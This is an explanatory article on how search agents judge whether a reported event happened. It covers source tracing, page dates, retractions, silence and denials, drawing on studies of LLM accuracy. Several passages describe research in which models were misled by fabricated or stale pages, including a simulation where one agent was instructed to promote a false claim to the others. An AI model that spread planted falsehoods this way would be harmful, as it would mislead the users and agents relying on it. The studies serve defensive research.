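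2. Open the credited source and repeat the first step, until you reach somebody who saw the event, a record of it or a statement by those involved.
3. If a page credits nobody, search for an unusual phrase, quotation or misspelling from it and look for the earliest page that contains the same words. Check also whether outlets with matching articles have the same owner.
4. Group the pages by root. Put pages with no traceable root aside, and do not count them as confirmation.
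5. Read the original report in each group, along with any page that contradicts it or adds evidence of its own.
6. If only one root remains, search for somebody else who was in a position to know.

Suppose nine pages report that the bridge collapsed. Four credit the same news agency, and two others, from newspapers that share an owner, match the agency's story word for word without crediting it. The seventh page is a press release from the road authority, which is the agency's only source. The eighth is an unsigned summary that says "reports indicate" a collapse. The ninth is a local radio station's interview with a driver who watched the bridge fall. The agent therefore has two original sources, the road authority and the driver.

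A single original source can sometimes be enough. The road authority would be very unlikely to announce the collapse of a bridge that was still standing, so its press release could settle the matter without the driver's account. Six reprints of an anonymous post would not, even in well-known newspapers. Tracing copies to the original report takes extra searches, and the original may be behind a paywall or no longer online. If the agent can't reach it, the copies still show what the report said, but the agent should count them as one report.

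The procedure can't detect sources that agree on a lie and then tell it separately, because each appears to have its own root and doesn't copy the other's words. In the news experiment, removing copies reduced the share of colluding lies that phi4 accepted only from 62% to 61%, and a rule that required two separate chains accepted 99% of them. Agents can also agree for the same bad reason without intending to deceive, as Hu and colleagues found when several agents read the same misleading fragments. The researchers suggest recording which fragments support each agent's conclusion and which connections the agent added. That would show that the agents relied on the same evidence, but two people who invented separate eyewitness accounts would still look independent.

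To guard against collusion, an agent has to consider whether the sources had a reason and an opportunity to coordinate, and look for evidence they don't control. If two directors of a company say that a rival's factory burned down, the agent should look for the fire service's log rather than a statement from a third director.

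## Dates: when the newest page is right and when it misleads

Two reports with separate origins may contradict each other only because they describe different moments. To notice this, an agent has to compare the right dates, and a web page has four:

- The event date is when the event happened, according to the page. If the page denies the event, it is the time up to which the denial applies.
- The publication date is when the page first appeared.
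- The modification date is when somebody last changed it.
- The crawl date is when a search engine or similar program downloaded it.

Suppose a rumour spreads on Monday that a bridge has collapsed, and the bridge actually collapses at 7 a.m. on Tuesday. The agent finds two pages.

| | Road authority: "The bridge has not collapsed" | Radio station: "The bridge has collapsed" |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | Up to Monday, 5 p.m. | Tuesday, 7 a.m. |
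| Publication date | Monday, 6 p.m. | Tuesday, 8 a.m. |
| Modification date | Wednesday (new phone number) | Tuesday, 8 a.m. |
| Crawl date | Thursday | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |

Both pages were right when they appeared. "No, this has not happened" was true on Monday but became false on Tuesday. An agent that sorted the pages by modification or crawl date would treat the notice as the latest news and tell the user that the bridge is standing. In Bayesian terms, the notice has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for a collapse on Tuesday, because the road authority would have published it on Monday whether or not the bridge collapsed the next day. The same is true of a fact-check page published before the event.

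Most research on dates concerns facts that change, such as which team a player belongs to, and there a newer page often replaces an older one. But a correct report that an event happened stays correct. Once the bridge has fallen, it will always be true that it fell, even after engineers rebuild it. A correct denial can go out of date, because the event may happen later. If a page from Thursday says that the bridge did not fall on Tuesday, it contradicts the radio report rather than updating it, and the agent has to find out which is wrong.

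The agent rarely sees all four dates. Google tells publishers to date a page by when it was published or updated, not by when the event it describes happened, so the agent usually has to find the event date in the text. The date beside a search result is an estimate. Google uses several signals to make it because "all factors can be prone to issues", according to an explanation quoted by Search Engine Journal.

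### Why the newest page can be wrong

The Chicago Tribune reported United Airlines' bankruptcy on 10 December 2002. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Everything Old Is New Again* (2008), the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper, mistakenly republished the article in September 2008 without its original date. This started a false story that the airline had gone bankrupt again. In Google's account, given in Cohen's *Update on United Airlines story* (2008), its crawler found a link to the article in a list of popular stories at 1:36 a.m. Eastern time on 7 September. Google News indexed the article as new because the only date on the page was that day's.

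Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstruct the next morning. An employee of a financial information company found the article while looking for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's news service at about 10:53. By 11:00 the share price had fallen from about $12 to $3. A Bloomberg headline appeared at about 11:03, the airline's denial at 11:16, and a correction explaining the mistake at 11:29. For 13 minutes, the newest report was also the least checked, as is common with breaking news. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, which was a clue to its age.

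Publishers sometimes change dates deliberately. Google (2019) warned them not to "artificially freshen" a story without adding significant information. A new page can also be fabricated. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) recounts how the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website about a 2026 hot-dog-eating championship that does not exist. The article ranked him first among technology reporters, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools soon repeated it to users. Comparing dates would not have exposed the article, because nobody had reason to write about the contest before he made it up.

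A recent page may also be accurate but about something else. An agent checking a rumoured explosion at a port might find this morning's report of a fire there, which neither confirms nor refutes the rumour. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test on office records, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an up-to-date figure for the wrong item. A revised memo had corrected one interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with the value 23. Asked for the value in the new row, the model answered 34.

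### How strongly dates influence models

Models can respond to a date even when it has no bearing on the answer. In Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, adding invented publication dates to passages moved some passages by as many as 95 places in the models' relevance rankings. All seven models tested, none released after 2024, favoured passages with recent dates.

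In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Jwa and colleagues (2026) tested crawl dates, which some web tools now pass to agents. They gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked a question that the newer version answered. For example, they asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The version from August 2024 listed the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the version from eight days before the question date listed the Boston Bruins. Each version came with an invented crawl date. In one condition, the newer version's crawl date matched the date in the question, and the older version's was a day later. They then swapped the two crawl dates and changed nothing else.

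The swap lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 percentage points, and instructions to ignore the crawl dates hardly helped. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost only 0.4 to 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The effect was much smaller when both crawl dates were months after the date in the question. Developers should probably hide crawl dates from agents built on weaker models.

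### TREK: whether the search or the reading fails

When an agent gives an outdated answer, it may have missed the right page or found it and believed another. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, built a set of tools called TREK to tell these apart. They took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing benchmarks. Their printed example concerns who has won the most awards for Album of the Year, so the results carry over to occurrence questions only in part. For each wrong answer, TREK works as follows:

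1. It checks whether the search returned the pages known to contain the answer, or others with the same information. If not, a judge model decides whether the agent's queries were poor or the search engine failed to answer good ones.
2. It gives the agent's model only the right pages and asks again. A wrong answer now means that the model can't interpret them.
3. If the model answers correctly, TREK adds the other pages that the search returned. If the answer becomes wrong again, those pages distracted the model.

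A single failure can involve both a search error and a reading error, so TREK runs the second and third steps even when the search missed the right page. Two human reviewers checked 94 failures and agreed closely with TREK's labels. The table gives accuracy at high reasoning effort. SealQA is the hardest of the three benchmarks.

| Model | Without search | With search | With search, SealQA only |
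|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.4% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 29.2% | 50.7% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 25.0% |

Six other open models scored between 16% and 35% with search.

Hu and colleagues traced the failures of the two best models. For GPT-5.4, 89% of failures involved an error after retrieval and 28% involved an error in searching. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23%. Most of the errors after retrieval were distractions, where the model could answer from the right pages alone but not when it also saw the others. Misreading the right pages was more common on harder questions.

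Search quality still matters. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool but only 41.0% with Tavily, a commercial search service, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The Tavily and DuckDuckGo scores are both lower than the 48.6% it reached without searching. Reading is the main bottleneck for agents that already have a very good search tool, but a poor tool may hurt results by supplying more distracting pages.

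### Which pages distract models

Earlier benchmarks made this problem look easier than it is. Hu and colleagues found that in the two closest to their own, LongSeal and HoH-QA, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the page with the right answer, so a model could pass by always choosing the newest page.

They therefore built a harder test from the same 144 questions, with a fixed set of pages for each so changes to the web could not affect the results. Each set contained the right pages and up to 20 misleading ones. The first version used only outdated pages as the misleading ones. The second mixed these with pages that answered a slightly different question, such as which singer, rather than which person, had won Album of the Year most often. For these, the researchers preferred pages newer than the right one. The third version added old pages with false new dates and copies of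 the right pages with the answer changed, all under web addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". The fourth was the same but hid every page's address.

The table shows accuracy for three models. In the filtering columns, each model first kept only the pages it judged relevant, reliable and still valid, then answered from those.

| Pages supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | With filtering | Qwen3.8-27B | With filtering | GLM-4.7-Flash |
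|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8% | – | 70.1% | – | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.6% | 56.8% |
| Outdated and off-target pages added | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.8% | 58.3% | 51.4% |
| False dates and false claims added | 43.1% | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% | 34.8% |
| The same, with addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% | 43.1% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's accuracy by only 6 to 8 points, while the hardest version roughly halved it. The number of misleading pages mattered little. When the only misleading pages were outdated ones, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well with 20 as with 10.

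Filtering helped GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B a lot against false pages but not against ordinary outdated ones. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the paper gives two incompatible sets of results, with filtering helping against false pages in one and doing serious harm in the other. Hu and colleagues tried two other remedies. One ranked pages by a combination of relevance and recency and kept the top ten. The other extracted each page's answer, evidence, date and source before comparing them. Neither helped consistently, and no remedy brought the models' accuracy in the hardest version close to their accuracy with only the right pages.

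The models relied heavily on dates and addresses. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the addresses of correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6. Fake sites on the real web rarely have names as suspicious as those in the test, so the version with hidden addresses may be closer to what an agent faces when a hoax looks professional. But the prompt told the models to sort conflicting answers by page date and choose the latest that still held. That method fails when pages are falsely dated, so the prompt may have caused some of the errors. The models also couldn't look for the original of a republished page, as an agent with live search could.

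### When an outdated page overrides a correct answer

An outdated page can also make a model wrong about something it would otherwise get right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. In 2024, for instance, the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* decision, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. The researchers counted an answer as poisoned only if the model was right without a document and wrong when given an outdated one.

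One line stating the old medical advice and its year overturned 30% of a small Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a small Qwen model's. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document over conflicting prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. With that instruction, the rates for four open models ranged from 66% to 91% in medicine, 20% to 62% in law, 41% to 54% in platform policy and 17% to 35% in software. Larger models did not consistently have lower rates. Llama 3.1 70B had both the highest rate (58 of 64 correct answers overturned in medicine) and the lowest (7 of 42 in software). In a separate test, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

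The lower figures are more relevant to search agents, because the higher ones come from models that were told to follow the document. An agent would also usually have more than one page. But even 30% is a high rate for a single line of text. The models followed good documents just as readily, answering correctly at least 97% of the time when given an up-to-date one.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models can tell when a document has stopped applying. They used 50 documents for which they could establish when each stopped applying, and asked about each as of one date before that and one date after. Only the date differed between the two questions, and the model had to change its answer. Qwen2.5-72B did so for 6 of the 50 documents and Llama 3.1 70B for 7. When the prompt stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer for all 50 and Llama 3.1 70B for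 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved much less.

The failure with dates alone is partly understandable, because an old document may still be valid. An agent needs other evidence that the situation has changed. In the bridge example, only the radio report shows when the Monday notice stopped being true. An agent could therefore mark the notice "applies only until Tuesday, 7 a.m." before it writes its answer. The experiment suggests that a large model would make good use of such a note, provided the agent has the time right.

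### Old facts in an agent's memory

Some agents store what they find and consult it in later conversations, so their memory can hold both "the minister is in office" from March and "the minister has resigned" from May. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent retrieves both versions of a fact. They gave two Qwen models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer statement. When the four were the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors repeated the old version.

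Many of the old versions were true and the "updates" were invented, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may have preferred what they had learned in training, so the results probably overstate how much an old statement alone sways a model.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real changes instead, such as a cyclist's move to a new team. When a memory system retrieved statements by their similarity to the question, the top result was out of date 53% of the time. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but usually left the old version in the results. One of the two models that read the results answered less accurately after the sorting.

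Overwriting the old statement avoids this. Murshed compared a system that overwrote old versions with one that kept everything, when both returned the same current statement first for every question. Without visible dates, the two models were 29.5 and 65.6 points more accurate with the system that overwrote. But overwriting is risky for news, because a false report of a resignation would erase the correct record that the minister is in office. It is safer to keep the old statement and mark it as superseded, with the date and source of the change, so that the agent can restore it if the newer report proves false.

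### Combining dates with the other evidence

An agent should use event dates to decide which pages are relevant, then weigh those pages by how their sources know what they report, whether the sources have a reason to lie and whether they are independent. *TimelyRAG* (2026), a retrieval method, follows the first part of this rule. It gives priority to the time a passage describes and uses the time the document became available as a supplement.

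The agent sets aside any denial that covers only the time before the alleged event. It keeps reports that the event happened, whatever their age, after checking that they concern the same event. If a report and a denial cover the same time, they conflict, and the later publication date alone doesn't show which is right. A later page deserves more weight if its writer had better information, for example because officials had reached the site by then, or if it withdraws the earlier report or explains why it was wrong.

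The agent should also check a displayed date when the answer depends on it. It can compare the date with details in the text, such as prices, job titles and days of the week, and search for a distinctive sentence to find any older copy. If the order is still unclear, the agent should leave it open, as the system described in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) does. That system orders two conflicting facts only if there are explicit cues, such as dates or words that announce a replacement, and does not default to the newest page when the cues contradict each other. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a search system that estimates for each query how old a page can be before it has probably expired, and checks the source and the claims separately. Such a cutoff suits questions about current prices or officeholders, but when the question is whether something happened years ago, it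 could remove the only good report.

At 11:05 on 8 September 2008, the rule would have given "undecided" on whether United Airlines had just filed for bankruptcy. The agent would have had a Bloomberg headline and the article it came from, which count as one source. The article did not say when the bankruptcy happened, and it gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares had been trading at about $12 that morning. A search for a new court filing would have found none. The airline's denial at 11:16 would have helped only a little, since a company in trouble might also deny a bankruptcy. The correction at 11:29 settled the question by tracing the story to December 2002.

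## Retracted and corrected reports

Publishers explain many retractions in much less detail than Bloomberg gave in its correction of the United Airlines story. A retraction by itself shows only that the publisher no longer stands behind its report, so the event may still have happened.

A retraction should therefore cancel the support that the report gave, and little more. In the bridge example, one report had a likelihood ratio of 90 and raised the probability of a collapse from 0.1% to 8%. Suppose the site withdraws half of its false reports within a week, but only 0.5% of its true ones. A withdrawal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.005 / 0.5, or 0.01. Together, the report and its withdrawal have a likelihood ratio of 90 × 0.01, or 0.9, so the probability returns to about 0.1%. If a second site had reported the collapse from its own enquiries, the probability would fall from 89% to about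 8%, because the second report still counts. If the second site had copied the first, the retraction would cancel both reports, even if the copy stayed online.

The reason for a retraction can change this result. If the site withdrew a tenth of its true reports because companies threatened to sue, a withdrawal would have a ratio of only 0.2, and the probability of the collapse would still be about 2%. If the site withdrew the story because its reporter had gone to the river and found the bridge standing, the agent would have an eyewitness report against the collapse, which is far stronger evidence than the withdrawal.

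An old report that its publisher has not withdrawn deserves a little more trust than a new one. With the first set of figures, a week without a withdrawal has a likelihood ratio of about 2 and raises the probability from 8% to 15%. This increase is justified only if the agent would have seen a withdrawal. A copy on a website that never updates its articles is no stronger evidence after a week than on the first day.

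A correction changes part of a report, so it matters only if the user's question depends on that part. Early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Ukrainian officials said that soldiers on Snake Island had refused to surrender to a Russian warship and had all died. The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland* reports that some of them had survived as prisoners. This correction reverses the answer to whether all the soldiers died, but not to whether there was a confrontation.

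### The missile that fell on Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was bombarding Ukraine, an explosion killed two men at a grain dryer in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press sent out an alert in which an anonymous US intelligence official blamed Russian missiles. Poland belongs to NATO, so a deliberate attack could have drawn the whole alliance into the war. According to a Washington Post account reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, the alert went to thousands of news outlets, and Reuters was among those that repeated it. Shortly after midnight, the agency warned newsrooms that a new assessment from three US officials contradicted the claim. That afternoon it replaced the online story with *Correction* (2022), explaining that the missiles were Russian-made but that Ukraine had most likely fired them in its own defence.

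| Claim about 15 November 2022 | Who supported it at first | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion in Przewodów killed two people | Polish firefighters and media | Unaffected |
| A Russian-made missile caused it | US and Polish officials | Unaffected |
| Russia fired the missile | An anonymous US intelligence official | Withdrawn, and probably false |

An agent that took the withdrawal to mean nothing had happened in Poland would wrongly deny that two people died. The phrase "Russian missile" added to the confusion because it can mean a missile made in Russia or one fired by Russia, and Ukraine also uses Russian-made weapons.

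The withdrawal alone did not establish who fired the missile, but other evidence points to Ukraine. Poland's president reached that view within days, and the US government had seen nothing to contradict it, according to DW's *Ukraine updates*. VOA reported that Kyiv insisted Russia was responsible. In 2023, Polish experts attributed the missile to Ukrainian air defence, but according to Rzeczpospolita's *Śledztwo w sprawie rakiety, która zabiła dwóch Polaków* (2026), their findings are secret, Ukraine has never confirmed them and the investigation is still suspended. Poland's conclusion is credible because Poland supports Ukraine and had little reason to clear Russia. Russia's denial was much less credible, though Russia was probably right about who fired the missile.

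Four years after the withdrawn report, a similar event did happen. On 20 November 2026, Russian weapons fell in three places in Poland during another attack on Ukraine. Cole (2026), in *Russian missiles crash inside Poland*, reported two missiles and a drone. The next day, 24 Канал's *В Польше заявляют, что в стране упала не две, а одна российская* (2026) revised the count to one missile and two drones. By 23 November, experts had identified all three as cruise missiles, according to Meduza's *All three ‘flying objects’ that fell in Poland turned out to be* (2026). The missile count changed twice, but neither change cast doubt on whether Russian weapons had landed in Poland. A search for "Russian missiles Poland" may now return pages about both years, so the agent has to match each report and correction to the right event. Otherwise it may reject the 2026 reports because of the 2022 correction,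 or read them as confirming the 2022 claim.

### Why agents miss retractions

A correction notice is often on a different page from the report it corrects. The Associated Press headed its notice "Correction: Russia-Ukraine-War story", which mentions neither Poland nor missiles, so an agent choosing from a list of search results has little reason to open it. Another outlet's article about the correction can be easier to find. Fox News' *Associated Press issues correction after reporting Russian missiles killed two people* (2022) mentions the missiles and the deaths in its headline and quotes the notice.

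Many copies never receive the notice. A student newspaper at the University of North Florida reprinted the original story as Associated Press' *AP source* (2022), and the text contains no correction. Grant and Pitas (2022), *Russian Missiles Hit Poland, Killing Two*, is a Reuters article about the Associated Press report, and the copy on the Washington Free Beacon's website has no correction in its text either. A US television station added the notice to its copy, Associated Press' *Missile hit Polish village near Ukraine border, 2 killed* (2022), but the page's web address still contains the false claim, and the new text misidentifies NATO's secretary-general as the UN's.

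An agent that traces copies of a report back to their source may also reach a dead link, which might mean that the outlet retracted the report or just reorganised its website. If the missing page was the only source for an alarming claim, the agent should look for a correction before relying on the copies. It can search for the outlet's name and the central claim together with "correction" or "retracted".

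A search extract can leave out a correction that appears on the page. In an updated version of the story, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that the new assessment contradicted the official who "told the AP that Russian missiles crossed into" Poland. An extract that began halfway through that sentence would appear to support the official's claim.

An agent should also check newer reports about the event instead of waiting for a formal notice, because they will often show that a story may be wrong before its publisher withdraws it. In this case, the correction came about a day after the alert, but within a few hours US and European officials were playing down the idea of a deliberate attack.

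### Evidence from retracted research

Researchers know most about retractions in science, because journals publish formal notices and the Retraction Watch database collects them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models could not search, but their knowledge cutoffs were at least nine months after the retractions. When asked whether each article had been retracted, GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered "no" for 82% of them, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%. Their responses often noted that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, so the models seem to have looked for a notice there without drawing on their training data.

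Even the correct answers often came with false reasons. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to data fabrication, whereas the journal's notice concerned the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. In about 49,000 answers based on the titles and abstracts of unretracted articles, the models made only 28 false claims of retraction. A "yes" from such a model therefore has a likelihood ratio of roughly 200 or more, though the retracted and unretracted articles differed in fame and subject. A "no" has a ratio of about 0.85, so it barely lowers the probability that an article was retracted.

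Gaps in training data may partly explain why models miss retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) reports that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train models, contains about 12,229 of 38,422 retracted papers, nearly a third. For 79% of a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia did not show that these gaps cause the errors in models' answers. People also miss retractions. In a separate sample, 53% of 397 retracted papers were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction.

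A retracted claim is not always false, as the recorded reasons for retraction show. Among the papers matched in peS2o, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and some gave several reasons. The findings of a plagiarised paper may be sound. When a journal retracts a duplicate, the other version still stands, so an agent that had counted the two as one study doesn't need to change its assessment of the evidence.

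Models do much better when corrections are labeled. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law and asked which version applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When labels gave the dates and identified the official correction, the four larger models chose it 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest chose it 65% of the time. The test was easy because the labels nearly gave the answer. But copies of a news story often lack such labels, and a search tool could add them.

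### A score for reliance on retracted work

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a retraction-aware score for AI systems that do research:

score = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

The denominator is 1 if the answer cites nothing. A neutral mention of a retraction does not lower the score. An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.95. A system that cites broadly from the scientific literature may often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare. Chauhan points out that this high score is not reassuring, because retracted papers cluster around contested and fraud-prone topics. The score is most useful for questions about those topics. Chauhan also cites a study in which a version of ChatGPT wrote 6,510 reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers without once mentioning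 the problems.

The formula ignores how much an answer depends on each citation. If the only paper that supports the conclusion is retracted, adding 49 sound papers on side issues raises the score from 0 to 0.98. An answer with no citations scores a perfect 1. For a question about whether an event happened, a better test would be whether any original report remains after the retracted ones and their copies are removed.

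Such a score would also be much harder to calculate for news, which has no equivalent of the Retraction Watch database and no permanent identifier that connects a notice to every copy. Agents may therefore miss news retractions more often than scientific ones. But newer reports soon contradict an important false story, so an agent may reach the right answer without seeing the notice. The results for offline models show that an agent should not treat a failure to remember a retraction as evidence that there was none, though they reveal little about agents that search.

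### When the source stops but its pages remain

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when false pages stay online. They invented 540 claims that each assigned a nonexistent person or thing to a category, such as a seventh member of the pop group IVE. Some resemble claims about events, because a group would have to announce a new member, but the researchers did not test reports of deaths or attacks.

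Each trial had six agents running the same model. One was told to promote the claim, and the other five were free to judge it. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a shared simulated web, exchanged messages and updated their private notes. The promoter and every agent that had accepted the claim then each published an article supporting it, and these articles appeared in later searches. The agents saw only titles and extracts, usually three per search, and could not check an official website.

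When the researchers simply asked about the claims, the ten models they tested accepted at most 9.1%. By the end of the trials, average acceptance was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. In one trial, a GPT-5.5 agent was uncertain about an invented Xiaomi wristband because it had found only one source. In the next round, its three search results were all articles by other agents in the trial, and it accepted the claim.

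In trials with two small models, the researchers then made the promoter stop halfway through. Acceptance changed by at most 0.8 percentage points over the remaining rounds. This is unsurprising because the articles were still online and the other agents received no notice that the promoter had stopped. The test is closer to a hoaxer losing interest than to a newspaper publishing a retraction.

The researchers tested corrections on Qwen3-8B, one of the small models. They also tried two precautions that applied from the start of a trial.

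| Measure | Agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7% |
| "Official source" label on genuine background pages | 83.4% |
| One article refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim was false | 27.8% |

The notice probably worked better than the article partly because every agent received it. The article competed with as many as 30 pages supporting the claim for three places in the search results. The notice also declared the claim false, whereas the instructions for the articles told the model writing them to treat missing support as a weakness of the original post, not as proof of the opposite. An ordinary retraction is more like the article because it withdraws support and may be hard to find.

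Yu and colleagues also varied how many of ten search results were fabricated, this time without discussion between agents. The other results covered related topics and did not contradict the claim. Qwen3-8B accepted 88.1% of the claims with one fabricated page and at least 98% with five or more, so it would still accept most of them if four of five false copies were deleted. Stronger models may accept fewer false claims. When Qwen3-8B wrote the promoter's articles, Claude Opus 5 accepted only 10% of a sample of the claims, compared with 47% of the full set when another copy of Claude Opus 5 was the promoter.

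## Silence, denials and fact-check pages

A retraction removes support for an event but seldom shows that the event did not happen. An agent has to look elsewhere for evidence against the event, such as the absence of coverage that a real event would have produced, a denial from somebody who would know, or a page by fact-checkers who have investigated the claim.

### Reasoning from silence

People often dismiss a rumour on the grounds that they would have heard about it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, credit him with the first systematic account of it and list his five conditions, which amount to the following:

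- Some source covers events of this kind.
- That source would reliably find out about the event and report it.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- It has reported nothing.
- The person drawing the conclusion would have come across a report.

In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, a 2022 newspaper column, Goldberg gives the collapse of the Eiffel Tower as a case that meets the conditions. If you haven't heard that it fell, it almost certainly hasn't. He contrasts this with the decline in extreme poverty over two decades, which was real but received little coverage. A friend refused to believe in the decline because he thought he would have heard about it.

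The last condition is the easiest for a search agent to fail. Somebody who follows the news meets it without trying, but a language model has no information from after its knowledge cutoff unless it searches.

By Bayes' rule, if finding a report would raise the probability of an event, finding none must lower it. The size of the drop depends on how likely the report was. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" fails wherever a source provides evidence of events when, and only when, they happen.

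In the bridge example, the probability of a collapse was 89% after two independent reports. Suppose that by evening the national news would cover 95% of real collapses and 2% of false ones, and the agent finds no national coverage. The likelihood ratio of this silence is 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.05, which lowers the probability to 29%. The table gives the result for other circumstances, again with invented figures.

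| Where and when the agent looks | Chance of finding coverage if the bridge fell | Chance if it did not | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| National news, that evening | 95% | 2% | 29% |
| The same, but the search misses 40% of articles | 57% | 1.2% | 78% |
| National news, ten minutes after the first report | 3% | 0.1% | 89% |
| National news, for a footbridge in a remote valley | 20% | 0.5% | 87% |
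| News in a country whose censor forbids the story | 10% | 0.5% | 88% |

In the last three rows, silence is almost no evidence that the event didn't happen. An agent can sometimes make it stronger evidence by checking a better source, such as the valley's own newspaper or foreign outlets beyond the censor's reach, or by waiting an hour and searching again. It should be especially cautious when local coverage is missing. Goldberg notes that many people still assume a level of local coverage that has disappeared along with the local outlets.

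How much a source's silence lowers the probability of an event depends mainly on how often the source covers real events, which isn't the case for a positive report. If national outlets cover 95% of real collapses, finding no national coverage lowers the probability to 29%. It would fall to 8% if they covered 99%, but only to 62% if they covered 80%. The rate of false reports matters little. If the outlets repeated 30% of false local reports instead of 2%, the probability would be 37% instead of 29%.

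An agent can also count the same silence several times. Pedersen and Kallestrup describe news passing from a global agency's reporters to the agency, and then to the national agencies that depend on it. If ten newspapers would all have taken the story from one agency, and that agency missed it, their silence should count only once.

Silence is most misleading when outlets have heard a claim and decided not to print it. In 2008, major US outlets began reporting that John Edwards, a former senator and presidential candidate, had had an affair. According to CJR's *Conflationary Pressure*, the story had already surfaced several times, starting a year earlier. An agent that searched only the major outlets during that year would have found almost nothing about a true story. Editors hesitate to report on private lives, anonymous allegations and anything that might bring a lawsuit, so their silence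 on these subjects is weaker evidence that nothing happened than their silence about a bridge collapse would be.

Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, observes that this kind of reasoning justifies dismissing a surprising claim with little discussion. That saves time with a hoax, but it also led Perplexity to deny the raid on Caracas. The reasoning works well when the event would have been public and easy to report. Full Fact asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, and British newspapers would almost certainly have reported a public quarrel between the two. But the same answer included the claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, with links to fake news articles as proof.

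### What a denial is worth

The strength of a denial depends on how much more likely its source is to deny a false report than a true one. In the bridge example, the road authority would seldom deny a real collapse, so its denial lowered the probability of a collapse from 89% to 17%. Suppose the denial comes instead from the company that built the bridge, which would deny 60% of true reports of a collapse in the first hours and 90% of false ones. Its denial has a likelihood ratio of two thirds, so the probability falls only to 84%.

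The two denials differ partly because the builder has more to lose from admitting a collapse, and partly because the road authority would look foolish within the hour if drivers found the road gone. A false denial is less tempting when others can easily expose it, so a denial of a public event usually counts for more than a denial of a private one. Edwards denied the affair before he admitted it, and a married candidate would probably have denied it whether or not the story was true.

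Some apparent denials are only reports of silence. A police spokesman who says "we have no reports of a collapse" may not have heard about it yet, so Goldberg's conditions apply to him as they do to a newspaper. His statement is weak evidence ten minutes after the supposed collapse but much stronger evidence by evening, because somebody would have called the police by then.

A denial can be narrower than the rumour. A government that says the finance minister "was not dismissed" has not ruled out that she resigned, and a company that calls a report "inaccurate" may object to only one number in it. An agent should compare the denial with the exact event in the user's question. A refusal to comment is not evidence either way if the organisation always refuses.

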